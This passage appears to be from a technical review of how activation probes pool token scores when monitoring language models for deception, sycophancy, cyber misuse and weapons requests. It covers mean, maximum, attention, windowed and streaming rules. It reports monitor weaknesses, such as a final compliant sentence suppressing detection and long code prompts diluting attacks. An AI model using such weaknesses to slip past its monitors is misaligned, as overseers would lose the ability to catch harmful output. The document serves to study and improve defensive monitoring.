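The calculations so far took the token scores as given, but a probe's scores depend on its training. Most training sets label whole texts rather than tokens, so the error on each text reaches the probe's weights through the aggregation rule. A probe trained with the mean therefore learns different weights from one trained with the maximum. On texts of up to a few hundred words, the mean, the maximum and the last token alone each perform best on some tasks.

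### What each rule teaches the probe

Training reduces the error through many small changes to the weights. For a linear probe, the change that one text causes is proportional to the error on that text and to the gradient of its aggregate score $f$:

$$\frac{\partial f_{\text{mean}}}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial f_{\text{max}}}{\partial w} = x_{i^*},$$

where $i^*$ is the highest-scoring token. Take a harmful text of 50 tokens in which one word carries all the evidence. Under the mean, that word has 2% of the weight in the update and ordinary words have the rest. Ordinary words also occur in harmless texts, which push the weights the other way, so with enough training data their contributions largely cancel. Under the maximum, a single token determines the entire update. Early in training it may well be the wrong token, because the initial weights are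 arbitrary. On harmless texts the maximum has an advantage, since each update lowers the score of the token most likely to cause a false alarm.

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) derives the same contrast for models that recognise an author's style. Mean pooling gives a punctuation mark as much gradient as a content word, whereas a rule that matches tokens with their closest counterparts in another text passes gradient only to the tokens it selects.

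An *attention probe* learns two lists of weights. One, $v$, scores the tokens, and the other, $q$, decides how much each token counts:

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,(v\cdot x_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q\cdot x_j}}.$$

The gradient of the aggregate score $f$ with respect to $q$ is $\sum_i a_i\,(v\cdot x_i - f)\,x_i$. Training therefore moves attention towards tokens that score above the aggregate when a harmful text scores too low, and towards tokens that score below it when a harmless text scores too high. The attention probe reduces to the mean when $q=0$ and to the softmax-weighted mean at temperature $\tau$ when $q=v/\tau$.

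Kramár and colleagues first pass the activations through a small neural network, then use a version with several heads, each with its own $q$ and $v$, and add up the results. In a blog post, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, adds a learned preference for early or late tokens. If the preference for late tokens is strong enough, the probe reads only the last token.

The flexibility of attention probes doesn't guarantee better performance. EleutherAI tested them on two small Gemma models from Google. On one collection of datasets, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes, while those with a single head gave mixed results. On another collection, last-token probes generally beat mean probes, and attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. Attention probes include last-token probes as a special case, but training did not reliably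 find this simpler rule.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical argument for the maximum. Its detector for hallucinations (false statements in a model's answers) turns each token's activations into 256 learned features, takes the maximum of each feature over the text and combines the maxima into one score. Averaging would shrink both a feature and its gradient if the feature is active on only some of the tokens. According to the paper's bound, the squared gradient is at least 100 times as large under the maximum as under the mean when every feature is active on 10% of tokens and each feature's highest token also has the largest activations.

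A larger gradient does not necessarily produce a better detector. Fujikawa and Sato train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, which would remove much of a uniform difference in gradient size between the rules. Their theorem also compares the rules only at identical weights, not over a whole training run.

Their experiments give better evidence. On short answers, with average lengths of 6 to 35 tokens, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of three models and four question sets when features were learned before pooling. The average gains were 0.015 to 0.021 AUROC. When they pooled the raw activations first and learned features afterwards, the maximum lost to the mean in nine of the twelve. With Llama-3.3-70B on one set of trivia questions, learning features before pooling instead of after raised the maximum's AUROC from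 0.880 to 0.937 and barely changed the mean's (0.913 to 0.911). The maximum seems to depend on features trained for max pooling.

### Six rules for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained six probes on the same Llama-3.3-70B activations, each with a different aggregation rule. The rules were the mean, the maximum, the softmax-weighted mean, attention, the last token alone, and a *maximum of rolling means*, which averages every run of 40 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

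OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 8,000 texts of roughly 20 to 200 words in English, French, German and Hindi. It first invented pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages to fit them. The researchers discarded texts that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or that contained the words that best predicted the label.

They tested the probes on six outside datasets: conversations with harmful requests, dialogues in which a model uses software tools, medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, statements about mental health, and prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-4o also labelled these examples, and half of those in each dataset were high-stakes.

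Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small differences between them. Attention scored highest on the development data, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. The mean was strongest when training data was scarce, and attention and softmax overtook it only once they had enough examples. The last token did consistently badly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means nearly matched these three only on the doctor–patient conversations. That dataset has just 86 test examples, so an AUROC near 0.9 is uncertain by about ±0.07.

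Only the three leading rules take every token into account. This fits McKenzie and colleagues' explanation that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, though they suggest that specific words may have mattered more in the doctor–patient set. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. Llama carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the last token's activations can also reflect the whole conversation. The last-token probe's failure suggests that these activations don't contain a usable summary of the stakes, perhaps because predicting the next word doesn't require one.

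The training data may also have made max pooling perform worse. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" strongly predicted the high-stakes label, and a classifier that only counted words classified 88.9% of the training data correctly. A probe trained with max pooling can do well on this data by learning a list of alarming words, then fail on conversations where the same words are harmless.

The attention probe's mean AUROC of 0.916 is compatible with the best probe's recall of only 43% at a 1% false alarm rate. If harmful and harmless scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.916 means that their averages lie 1.95 standard deviations apart. The threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, so only about 35% of harmful cases score above it. Under the same assumptions, 90% recall at that false alarm rate would require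 an AUROC of about 0.995. A gain of one or two hundredths in AUROC from a better pooling rule therefore leaves such a probe far from usable on its own. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that it could run at a false alarm rate of 20% to 40% as the first stage of a cascade.

### Tasks where the last token wins

Bajwa and Poesio repeated part of the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, with last-token, mean and attention probes. On the conversations with harmful requests, the mean and attention probes, which use every token, reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, against 0.69 for the last-token probes. But for *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, last-token probes did best, with a top AUROC of 0.88 on unfamiliar arithmetic questions, and mean probes did worst.

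The reversal is due to the data. In the sycophancy set, a professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant replies either that it believes the city is in Germany or that it believes the city is in Kyrgyzstan. The replies are identical until the final word, and averaging mixes that word with a dozen uninformative ones. The attention probe performed nearly as well as the best methods because it could learn which tokens to weight. In one example it gave 38% of its weight to the word that echoed the user's claim.

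Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found an even larger advantage for the last token. Their probe judges whether a described case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. On cases of at most 512 tokens from 20 areas of regulation, the average AUROCs were:

| Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over the response only | 0.932 |
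| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

Averaging over only the response tokens recovered most of the performance the mean had lost, so which tokens were included mattered more than whether the method averaged them or used only the end. A simple word-frequency model scored 0.896, higher than both the maximum and the mean over all tokens.

The last token's advantage depends on how the text is arranged. When Sadhu and colleagues reordered the text to end with the rule rather than the case, the AUROC fell to 0.668. Ending the text with one added sentence in the tone of a compliant company made the probe miss 72.4% of the violations it had caught, while an opposing sentence at the beginning had almost no effect. Whoever writes the last sentence can therefore largely determine the probe's verdict. Mean pooling would give a 13-token addition about 3% of the weight in a 400-token text.

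*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* found that the best pooling method varied even within a single family of tasks. The last token worked best for recognising sentences about the environment, while the maximum worked best for those about social matters and corporate governance. The paper's tentative explanation is that the environmental task was easy enough for the last token to suffice, while the other two depended on a few strong signals.

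### Training under one rule and scoring under another

Some comparisons change the scoring rule without retraining the probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* makes six such comparisons, across three models and two concepts (whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive). In all six, the maximum over tokens did worse than the last token. The table shows the AUROC of the last-token probe and how it changed under the other rules.

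| Concept | Model | Last token | Change under maximum | Change under mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

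The researchers did not test the mean and the maximum on equal terms. For the mean, they averaged each text's activations and fitted new weights to the averages. For the maximum, they applied the weights fitted at the last token to every token. Those weights partly serve to cancel variation unrelated to the concept, but they were fitted only to the variation at the last token. Earlier tokens vary in other ways, so the maximum can select a token that scores high because of unrelated variation.

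Taking the maximum over tokens can lower AUROC when earlier tokens carry no information about the label. For example, suppose that last-token scores are normally distributed and give an AUROC of 0.957. If ten earlier tokens add scores distributed like those of harmless last tokens, whatever the label, the AUROC of the maximum drops to about 0.84. A probe trained with max pooling could learn to give those tokens low scores, because each false alarm in training would lower the score of the token that caused it.

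The researchers also tried fitting the weights to averaged activations and scoring with the maximum, but this never did better than using the last token. Averages vary less than single tokens, so there was still a mismatch between training and scoring. McKenzie and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the maximum, since they trained their probe with the same rule they used to score it, and it still did worse on most datasets.

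Engineers sometimes deliberately aggregate scores differently in training and in use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for example, trained with the mean and scored with the maximum of a running average. Kramár and colleagues tested the same method to avoid the expense of training on long prompts. When used, their own "MultiMax" probe takes the highest-scoring token for each head, but it does not always do so in training. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues use a milder mismatch. They average the scores over a sliding window in training, but use an exponential average in the live system because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

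When training uses many tokens but a few tokens can change the score, the threshold must be chosen to suit the scoring rule rather than the training rule.

### How much the choice matters

The mean has been the usual choice for detecting deception since *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). According to Bajwa and Poesio, the probe in that paper scores every token of the assistant's reply and averages the scores. It was trained on pairs of conversations that contain the same true statement, cut off before it is complete, a design that Bajwa and Poesio later reused. The probe is meant to detect the model's intention, which could be present at every token, so averaging is reasonable.

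Bajwa and Poesio tested this practice on the smaller Llama model. On two outside deception datasets combined, a logistic-regression probe, the type Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues favoured, scored 0.722 with the mean and 0.571 with the last token. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the two classes' average activations, scored 0.696 with the last token. How much performance suffered from using only the last token therefore depended heavily on how the researchers fitted the probe's weights.

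*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that pooling hardly matters. The researchers trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying four choices, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each explained. The system prompts in the training pairs explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the training statements 2.5% and token selection 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0% and token selection 0.3%.

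Their paper calls the last factor a "token aggregation strategy", but its five options differ in which tokens enter the score:

- the first 5 tokens of the reply
- the first 10
- all but the last 5
- all but the last 10
- only the formatting tokens of the chat

None of the options replaces the mean with a maximum, a softmax-weighted mean or learned attention, and none uses only the final token, so the 0.6% is weak evidence about the choice of aggregation function. Two of the options, all but the last 5 tokens and all but the last 10, also cover mostly the same tokens in any long reply.

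The percentages also exaggerate the contrast, because variance is a squared quantity. The effect of the prompt was 118 times that of token selection in variance, but about 11 times in standard deviations. A small average effect can also result from large effects that cancel. If one rule helps on high-stakes conversations and hurts on sycophancy, as in Bajwa and Poesio's results, an average over both tasks would show almost no difference. Natarajan and colleagues analyzed 50 examples from each of three deception datasets, so their analysis could not detect differences between such unlike tasks.

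The choice of prompt also matters. With the standard honest and deceptive prompts, the AUROC on one set of lies told under pressure was 0.374, worse than chance. Training prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697 with the same pooling rule. No pooling comparison on short texts reported here produced a gain that large.

Some comparisons of pooling functions also show small differences. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) predicts whether an answer is correct from how widely each attention head spreads its attention. Across two models and three question sets, averaging over tokens was best or tied for best, and taking the maximum came within about 0.02 AUROC of the average.

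The effects of pooling can be hard to tell apart from side effects of the implementation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines probes trained on the difference between two versions of a claim that differ only in the final token. Everything before that token cancels in the subtraction, so mean pooling gives the last-token difference divided by the length of the text. This adds no information and gives long claims less weight. Removing the division lowered the share of claims that one probe classified as true from 66% to 55%.

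Rounding caused a larger error in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026). Its average-pooling probe computed two numbers in the thousands and based its decision on a difference of about 1 between them. The paper first used a low-precision number format that could represent only values 8 to 16 apart at that size, so rounding erased the difference and average pooling scored near chance. The max-pooled probe did not have this problem, so the first version of the paper compared it with an average-pooling probe that was not working correctly.

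## Pooling over tokens in long inputs and live streams

Changing the pooling rule usually changed the AUROC by a few hundredths on short texts, but on prompts of about a million tokens it can determine whether a probe catches nearly every attack or almost none. Kramár and colleagues measured this long-prompt effect with probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

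### Short training prompts, million-token tests

The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model and were trained on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short single prompts. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were almost entirely program code, with one harmful or harmless request somewhere in it. The training data contained no long prompts, and neither did the validation data, which the researchers used to set each probe's threshold and pick the best of 100 training runs. For comparison, they also trained one attention probe on long prompts.

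| Probe and scoring rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention in training, maximum in scoring | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum in training and scoring | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
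| Window attention in training, maximum in scoring | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| Attention over all tokens, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean probe caught 0.87% of long attacks and flagged 0.5% of long harmless prompts, so it barely beat random flagging. A 500-token request makes up 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt. If each token in the request scored 10 points higher than ordinary code, the average would rise by only 0.006.

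An attention probe can give a short passage most of the weight, but the longer the prompt, the more strongly it has to favour that passage. Suppose $k$ relevant tokens each have an attention score $g$ higher than the other $n-k$. Together they receive a share

$$\frac{k\,e^{g}}{k\,e^{g}+(n-k)}$$

of the weight. With 100 relevant tokens and $g=5$, that share is 94% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 1.6% in one of 900,000. To reach 94% in the long prompt, $g$ would have to be about 11.9, and short training prompts give the probe little reason to learn such a large gap. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe's weighting makes it trigger too often on long prompts, but their results show the opposite error, with no false alarms and 88% of attacks missed.

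Training on long prompts fixed the problem but took 22 times the usual training resources, because the activations don't fit in memory. A probe that used attention within short windows did about as well without any long training prompts. The reported miss rates are consistent with a test set of about 231 long attacks. In that case, the windowed probe would have missed seven and the probe trained on long prompts three, which is too few to tell which is better. Long prompts were also hard for language models used as monitors, which read the text directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55%.

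When the researchers took the maximum token score from a probe trained with attention, they caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The same probe flagged 1.88% of short harmless coding prompts. If those short prompts had 10,000 tokens each, a long prompt would have 90 times as many chances for a false alarm, and if those chances were independent, the probe would flag 82% of long harmless prompts. The lower measured rate suggests that false alarms cluster in certain texts, as they do when scores are correlated.

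Much of this false alarm problem comes from setting the threshold on short prompts. An appendix gives results for an earlier selection procedure that put less weight on misses. This favours higher thresholds and may also pick different training runs. Under that procedure, the attention-trained probe scored by the maximum flagged 3.82% of long harmless prompts and missed 2.16% of long attacks. The moving-average probe flagged 4.19% and missed 4.76%. Both still made more errors of each kind than the window-trained probe scored by the maximum did at its original threshold, so the threshold does not fully explain the window's advantage.

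Windows seem to help only on long inputs. On a set of ordinary classification tasks with the open model Gemma 2 9B, attention over all tokens had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for attention within windows.

### Three rules between the mean and the maximum

**Maximum of an exponential moving average.** This rule keeps a running score $E_t$ that mixes each new token's score $s_t$ with the previous value:

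$$E_t=\alpha s_t+(1-\alpha)E_{t-1},\qquad E_0=0.$$

The aggregate is the highest $E_t$ in the text. Both studies that tested the rule used $\alpha=0.5$, which gives the newest token half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the last four together 94%. Earlier text has almost no influence on $E_t$, so a long prompt can't dilute a harmful passage.

The rule comes from 2025 work by Cunningham and colleagues on prompts about biological weapons. They trained a mean probe and first scored it by the mean. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which needed about 0.6% of the computation of the model it protected. When they scored the probe by the moving average instead, its performance was between that of classifiers that needed 2% and 9%. The improvement came entirely from scoring, since the probe was trained the same way for both rules.

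The two studies apply the rule to different scores. Cunningham and colleagues first pass each token's score through a sigmoid, which caps it at 1. After a harmless stretch with scores near 0, one alarming token can raise the average to at most 0.5, two in a row to 0.75 and three to 0.875, so crossing any threshold above 0.5 takes at least two alarming tokens. Kramár and colleagues average the raw, uncapped scores, so a single extreme token can cross any threshold. This may partly explain why their moving-average probe flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts.

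**Maximum of rolling means.** This rule takes the highest average over any $w$ consecutive tokens. With $w=40$, it mostly lost to the mean on the short texts of McKenzie and colleagues. Kramár and colleagues used windows of 10 tokens and replaced the plain average with an attention-weighted one:

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}a_j},\qquad f=\max_t \bar v_t.$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ its attention weight. The weights are normalised within each window, so adding a million tokens of code elsewhere leaves the score of a harmful window unchanged, though it adds more windows that could trigger a false alarm. The protection against a stray token is weaker than with equal weights, because if that token receives most of the attention in its window, the window's score will be close to the token's own.

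**One maximum per head.** In the MultiMax rule, each head $h$ takes the highest token score under its own weights $v_h$, and the probe adds up the results:

$$f=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\; v_h\cdot y_j,$$

where $y_j$ is the activation of token $j$ after a small neural network has transformed it. The heads may pick tokens that lie far apart, so the total can be higher than any single token would score. This lets the probe combine different kinds of evidence, but it can also combine unrelated accidents.

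The second effect grows with length. For independent standard normal scores, the expected maximum rises by about 1.6 between 1,000 and 900,000 tokens. With $H$ independent heads, the sum of their maxima rises by about $1.6H$, while its standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{H}$. At 1,000 tokens the standard deviation of one maximum is about 0.35, so the rise is about 4.6 standard deviations for one head and 14 for ten. Adding heads therefore makes a threshold that suits short prompts less suitable for long ones.

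The false alarm rates fit this account. A 20-head probe trained and scored with one maximum per head flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 7.8% for the version with fewer heads. A 20-head probe trained with windows flagged 6.5% when scored by one maximum per head and 1.0% when scored by its windows. However, results for the per-head maximum varied widely between training runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

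Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. An early successful version took one maximum per head and learned a weight for each. The final version also used each head's minimum, and it missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. The search used error rates on some long prompts as feedback, so although the paper presents the probe as trained only on short prompts, its success is weaker evidence that a rule can generalise to long inputs when none were used to develop it.

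### What the window length trades away

A longer window averages out more noise but includes more harmless text around a short harmful passage. Suppose a passage of $L$ tokens raises each score by $m$ standard deviations, and the noise in different tokens is independent. The average over $w$ tokens has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{w}$. In those units, the best-placed window rises by

$$m\sqrt{w}\ \text{ if } w\le L,\qquad \frac{mL}{\sqrt{w}}\ \text{ if } w> L.$$

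The signal stands out most when the window is exactly as long as the passage. For a passage of 16 tokens, each shifted by 2, the rise is as follows:

| Window length | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 2 |
| 4 tokens | 4 |
| 16 tokens | 8 |
| 64 tokens | 4 |
| 256 tokens | 2 |
| All 900,000 tokens | 0.03 |

With a million independent positions, a 1% false alarm rate requires a threshold of about 5.6 standard deviations. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the exact threshold is slightly lower. At 5.6, only windows of about 8 to 32 tokens would give this passage an even chance of detection. The two extremes, a one-token window (the plain maximum) and a window covering the whole text (the mean), both miss it.

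A moving average with $\alpha=0.5$ reduces noise only as much as a plain average of three tokens. The same 16-token passage raises this moving average by about 3.5 standard deviations, which is not enough. With $\alpha=0.1$, the rise is about 7.1 standard deviations, close to what the best window gives.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues varied the window length of a probe that detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Performance improved as the window grew from one token to around 16, then declined. They truncated their test conversations at 20,000 tokens. For much longer texts, the calculation above still favours a window about as long as the harmful passage, because text length affects the threshold but not the rise.

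Windows also delay the alarm. If harmless tokens score 0, harmful ones score 5 and the threshold is 3, the mean over a 16-token window crosses the threshold only at the tenth harmful token, while an exponential moving average with $\alpha=0.5$ crosses it at the second. This delay doesn't matter when the monitor reads a prompt before the model answers, but in a live answer the user may already have received the harmful tokens.

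### One summary for nine test sets

Kramár and colleagues tested every monitor on nine datasets and combined the nine error rates into one "test error". Five datasets contain attacks: one has short attacks, one has long attacks, one has attacks spread over several turns, and two have different kinds of prompts designed to evade safeguards. Two contain ordinary traffic, one short and one long, and two contain *hard negatives*, harmless questions about computer security that resemble attacks.

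By this summary, the mean probe (6.18%) does better than the moving-average probe (8.63%), even though the mean probe misses 99% of long attacks. A plain average of the nine error rates reverses the order, with about 35% for the mean probe and 16% for the moving-average probe.

The paper's formula gives each miss rate a weight of 5, each false alarm rate on hard negatives a weight of 2 and each false alarm rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, then divides by the sum of the weights. Applied literally to the nine datasets, it would give 12.3% for the mean probe and 8.5% for the moving average, which contradicts the printed order. The printed figures follow if one first averages the error rates within each group and then applies the weights to the three averages:

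$$\text{test error}=\frac{5\,\overline{\text{misses}}+2\,\overline{\text{hard negatives}}+50\,\overline{\text{ordinary traffic}}}{57}.$$

This reproduces the test error of every monitor in the main table to within rounding. The appendix weights misses by 1 instead of 5, and its figures also follow from group averages, this time divided by 53.

Averaging within groups first changes how much each dataset counts. The five attack datasets share a weight of 5 and the two ordinary-traffic datasets share a weight of 50, so each attack dataset has a weight of 1 and each ordinary-traffic dataset has a weight of 25. Missing every long attack adds 1.75 percentage points to the test error, as much as flagging 4% of long harmless prompts. The mean probe's failure on long attacks adds 1.7 points to its error, while the moving-average probe's false alarms on long traffic add 5.9 points.

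Weighting false alarms heavily is reasonable when attacks are rare, since a monitor that blocks one ordinary request in eight is unusable. But a summary that gives so little weight to one kind of attack can hide a monitor's failure to detect it. The attention probe misses 92% of long attacks but still ties for third among 15 monitors under the appendix's weights.

The plain average doesn't compare the probes fairly either, because the researchers chose each threshold to minimise the weighted error on the validation data. A probe tuned to keep false alarms low on ordinary traffic will look worse under a rule that counts misses and false alarms equally. A fair comparison under another summary would require choosing the thresholds again for it.

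A monitor can also achieve a low miss rate simply by flagging almost everything in a category. The moving-average probe missed 5% of attacks spread over several turns, the second-lowest rate in the table, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The windowed probe missed 26% of the attacks and flagged 11% of the harmless conversations.

### Live streams and the running maximum

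A monitor of a live answer receives one score at a time. If it stops the answer at the first score above the threshold, its verdict after $t$ tokens depends on the running maximum

$$R_t=\max(R_{t-1},s_t),$$

which can never fall. Later harmless text can lower an average, but it cannot undo an alarm that has already stopped the answer. The maximum is therefore part of the monitor even when a paper describes its probe as a mean or an attention probe. It would not be if an alarm led to a reversible action, such as steering the model towards a safer reply for as long as the score stays high.

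Checking an average after every token also changes the rule. Kramár and colleagues show how an attention probe can update its weighted average $A_n$ when a new token arrives with value $v_{n+1}$ and attention score $u_{n+1}$:

$$A_{n+1}=A_n+\beta_{n+1}(v_{n+1}-A_n),\qquad \beta_{n+1}=\frac{e^{u_{n+1}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}e^{u_j}}.$$

Each head stores only its current average and the sum of the exponentials, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. But a monitor that compares every $A_n$ with the threshold is using the maximum of all the running averages, the first of which is a single token's score. Suppose a monitor checks a plain running mean of independent standard normal scores against 0.0233, the threshold that gave a 1% false alarm rate for the final mean of 10,000 tokens. It would stop 49% of harmless texts at the first token. A streaming monitor that uses averages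 needs a minimum number of tokens before it can raise an alarm, or a threshold that starts high and falls.

The chance of a false alarm grows as a session gets longer. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, using sessions in which Beam, a language model from Reflection AI, works as an agent with software tools. The median session had about 19,000 tokens and the longest 221,000. Their probe has a memory of 128 numbers, which a recurrent network updates at every token, learning how much of the earlier text to retain. A language model divided the sessions into *chunks*, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled most of them as harmful or harmless.

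They took the highest token score in each chunk and flagged a session if any chunk crossed its threshold. Because one false alarm can interrupt an entire session, they set the thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless validation sessions raised an alarm. On the test data, the probe flagged 0.80% of chunks in harmless sessions and 5.44% of harmless sessions. The published totals give an average of about 13 labelled chunks per harmless session. If chunks raised false alarms independently, about 10% of 13-chunk sessions would be flagged. The actual rate is lower because sessions vary in length and false alarms tend to occur together.

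The false alarm rate also depends on the unit of measurement. Over all harmless chunks, the probe's rate was 10.83%, twice the rate for harmless sessions, because it flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks inside harmful sessions. Alfano and colleagues inspected some of these by hand, and many appeared to contain harmful content that the labelling model had missed.

The recurrent probe remained usable in longer sessions. At the same thresholds, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens. A probe that scored each token separately flagged 0.65%, and an attention probe that averaged over everything so far flagged 1.62%. The recurrent probe also had the fewest false alarms of the three in sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, but it flagged only about 18 sessions across all lengths, so differences at any particular length are uncertain.

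A running maximum counts a session as flagged whether the alarm comes early or late. The recurrent probe flagged 94.1% of the 2,828 harmful sessions at some point. Its first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279 sessions, within that chunk in 1,586 and later in 795. The probe had therefore flagged only 66% of harmful sessions by the end of the first harmful chunk, and some of the early alarms may have been accidental. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They grade the harm of a complete answer but count the attack as stopped if the monitor flags any point in it, which may understate how often attacks succeed.

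### Training a probe for the stream

Most training labels describe a whole conversation, but a streaming probe has to score every prefix of it. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. If training weights every position equally, that paragraph appears once labeled "harmful" and once labeled "harmless", so the best prediction for it is 50%. The probe would learn to give harmless text a high score because of what sometimes follows it.

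*Constitutional Classifiers++* changes the training in two ways. The probe first averages its raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score $\bar z_t$ at each position. The first 15 positions do not count towards the loss unless the text is shorter than 16 tokens, so every counted score normally rests on a full window. The loss then weights the remaining positions by their smoothed scores:

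$$\mathcal L=\sum_t w_t\,\ell(\bar z_t,y),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that grows when the probe is confident and wrong. Cunningham and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 1.

Suppose a harmful exchange has a harmless opening of 900 positions that score −5, followed by 100 positions that score 3. An equal-weight average gives a loss of 4.5, nearly all of it from the opening. The weighted loss is 0.06, because the opening has only 0.3% of the weight. If all 1,000 positions score −5, however, they have equal weights and the loss is 5.0, so the weighted loss still penalizes a probe that misses the harm altogether.

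The same weights also increase the loss from false alarms. In a harmless exchange where one position scores 3 and the other 999 score −5, the equal-weight loss is only 0.01, but the weighted loss is 2.3 because the high-scoring position receives 75% of the weight. The larger penalty is fitting because in operation one flag blocks the rest of the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with both, one or neither of these changes and compared them on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain weapons information. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. The probe with neither change let the most attacks succeed. Smoothing and weighting each helped alone, but combining them worked best, and a probe that used both and read all layers had an attack success rate of about 1.4%.

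Cunningham and colleagues tried training a probe with the exact rule used in operation, predicting the label at each position from the highest probability so far. They also tried starting with ordinary predictions and gradually moving to the running maximum. Both methods did worse than the softmax-weighted loss with smoothing. The researchers point out that with a running maximum, the gradient flows only through the highest-scoring position, which can make training difficult. The softmax-weighted loss emphasizes high scores but lets other positions contribute as well.

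Alfano and colleagues apply nearly the same loss separately to each labelled chunk, and show that it converges to the loss of the chunk's highest score as the temperature approaches zero. Their probe uses a temperature of 0.1, much closer to that limit. They also treat the weights as constants when they compute gradients. If gradients also flow through the weights, training can reduce the loss on a harmful exchange by lowering the scores of its harmless opening, which shifts weight to the part the probe already classifies correctly.

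Smoothing was less clearly useful in their experiments. They used validation data to choose between no smoothing and a four-token window for several probe designs. Two designs with a memory did better with the window, but the probe that scored each token separately and two attention designs did better without it. They did not test a 16-token window, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier ablation.

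The labels made a larger difference. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical recurrent probes with either one label per chunk or one per session. They compared them by a version of the AUROC that covers only false alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At one of three learning rates, the results were:

| Training labels | Harmful requests | Harmful assistance | Whole sessions |
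|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

At the other two learning rates as well, session labels produced a probe that was slightly better at recognising harmful sessions but much worse at locating the harm within them. Such a probe may be good enough for reviewing a session after it has ended, but a monitor that has to intervene at the harmful passage and let the harmless ones through needs the chunk labels.

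## Combining attention heads and layers

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, or 5,120 heads in total, regardless of prompt length. A rule that combines heads or layers therefore has no more components that could raise a false alarm on a long text than on a short one. Each head also applies the same weights to every text, whereas the token at a given position varies, so an operator can measure a head's normal behaviour, rescale it, weight it or leave it out.

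Those options matter because heads and layers differ far more than tokens scored by a single probe do. Their outputs have different scales, and only some carry the signal. Neighbouring layers also tend to be correlated, because each layer adds an update to the activations it receives. Averaging six layer scores with pairwise correlations of 0.9 reduces the standard deviation by only 4%, compared with 59% if the scores were independent.

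### The largest score and the most abnormal one

Suppose a monitor computes one score in each of three layers, and a new input arrives:

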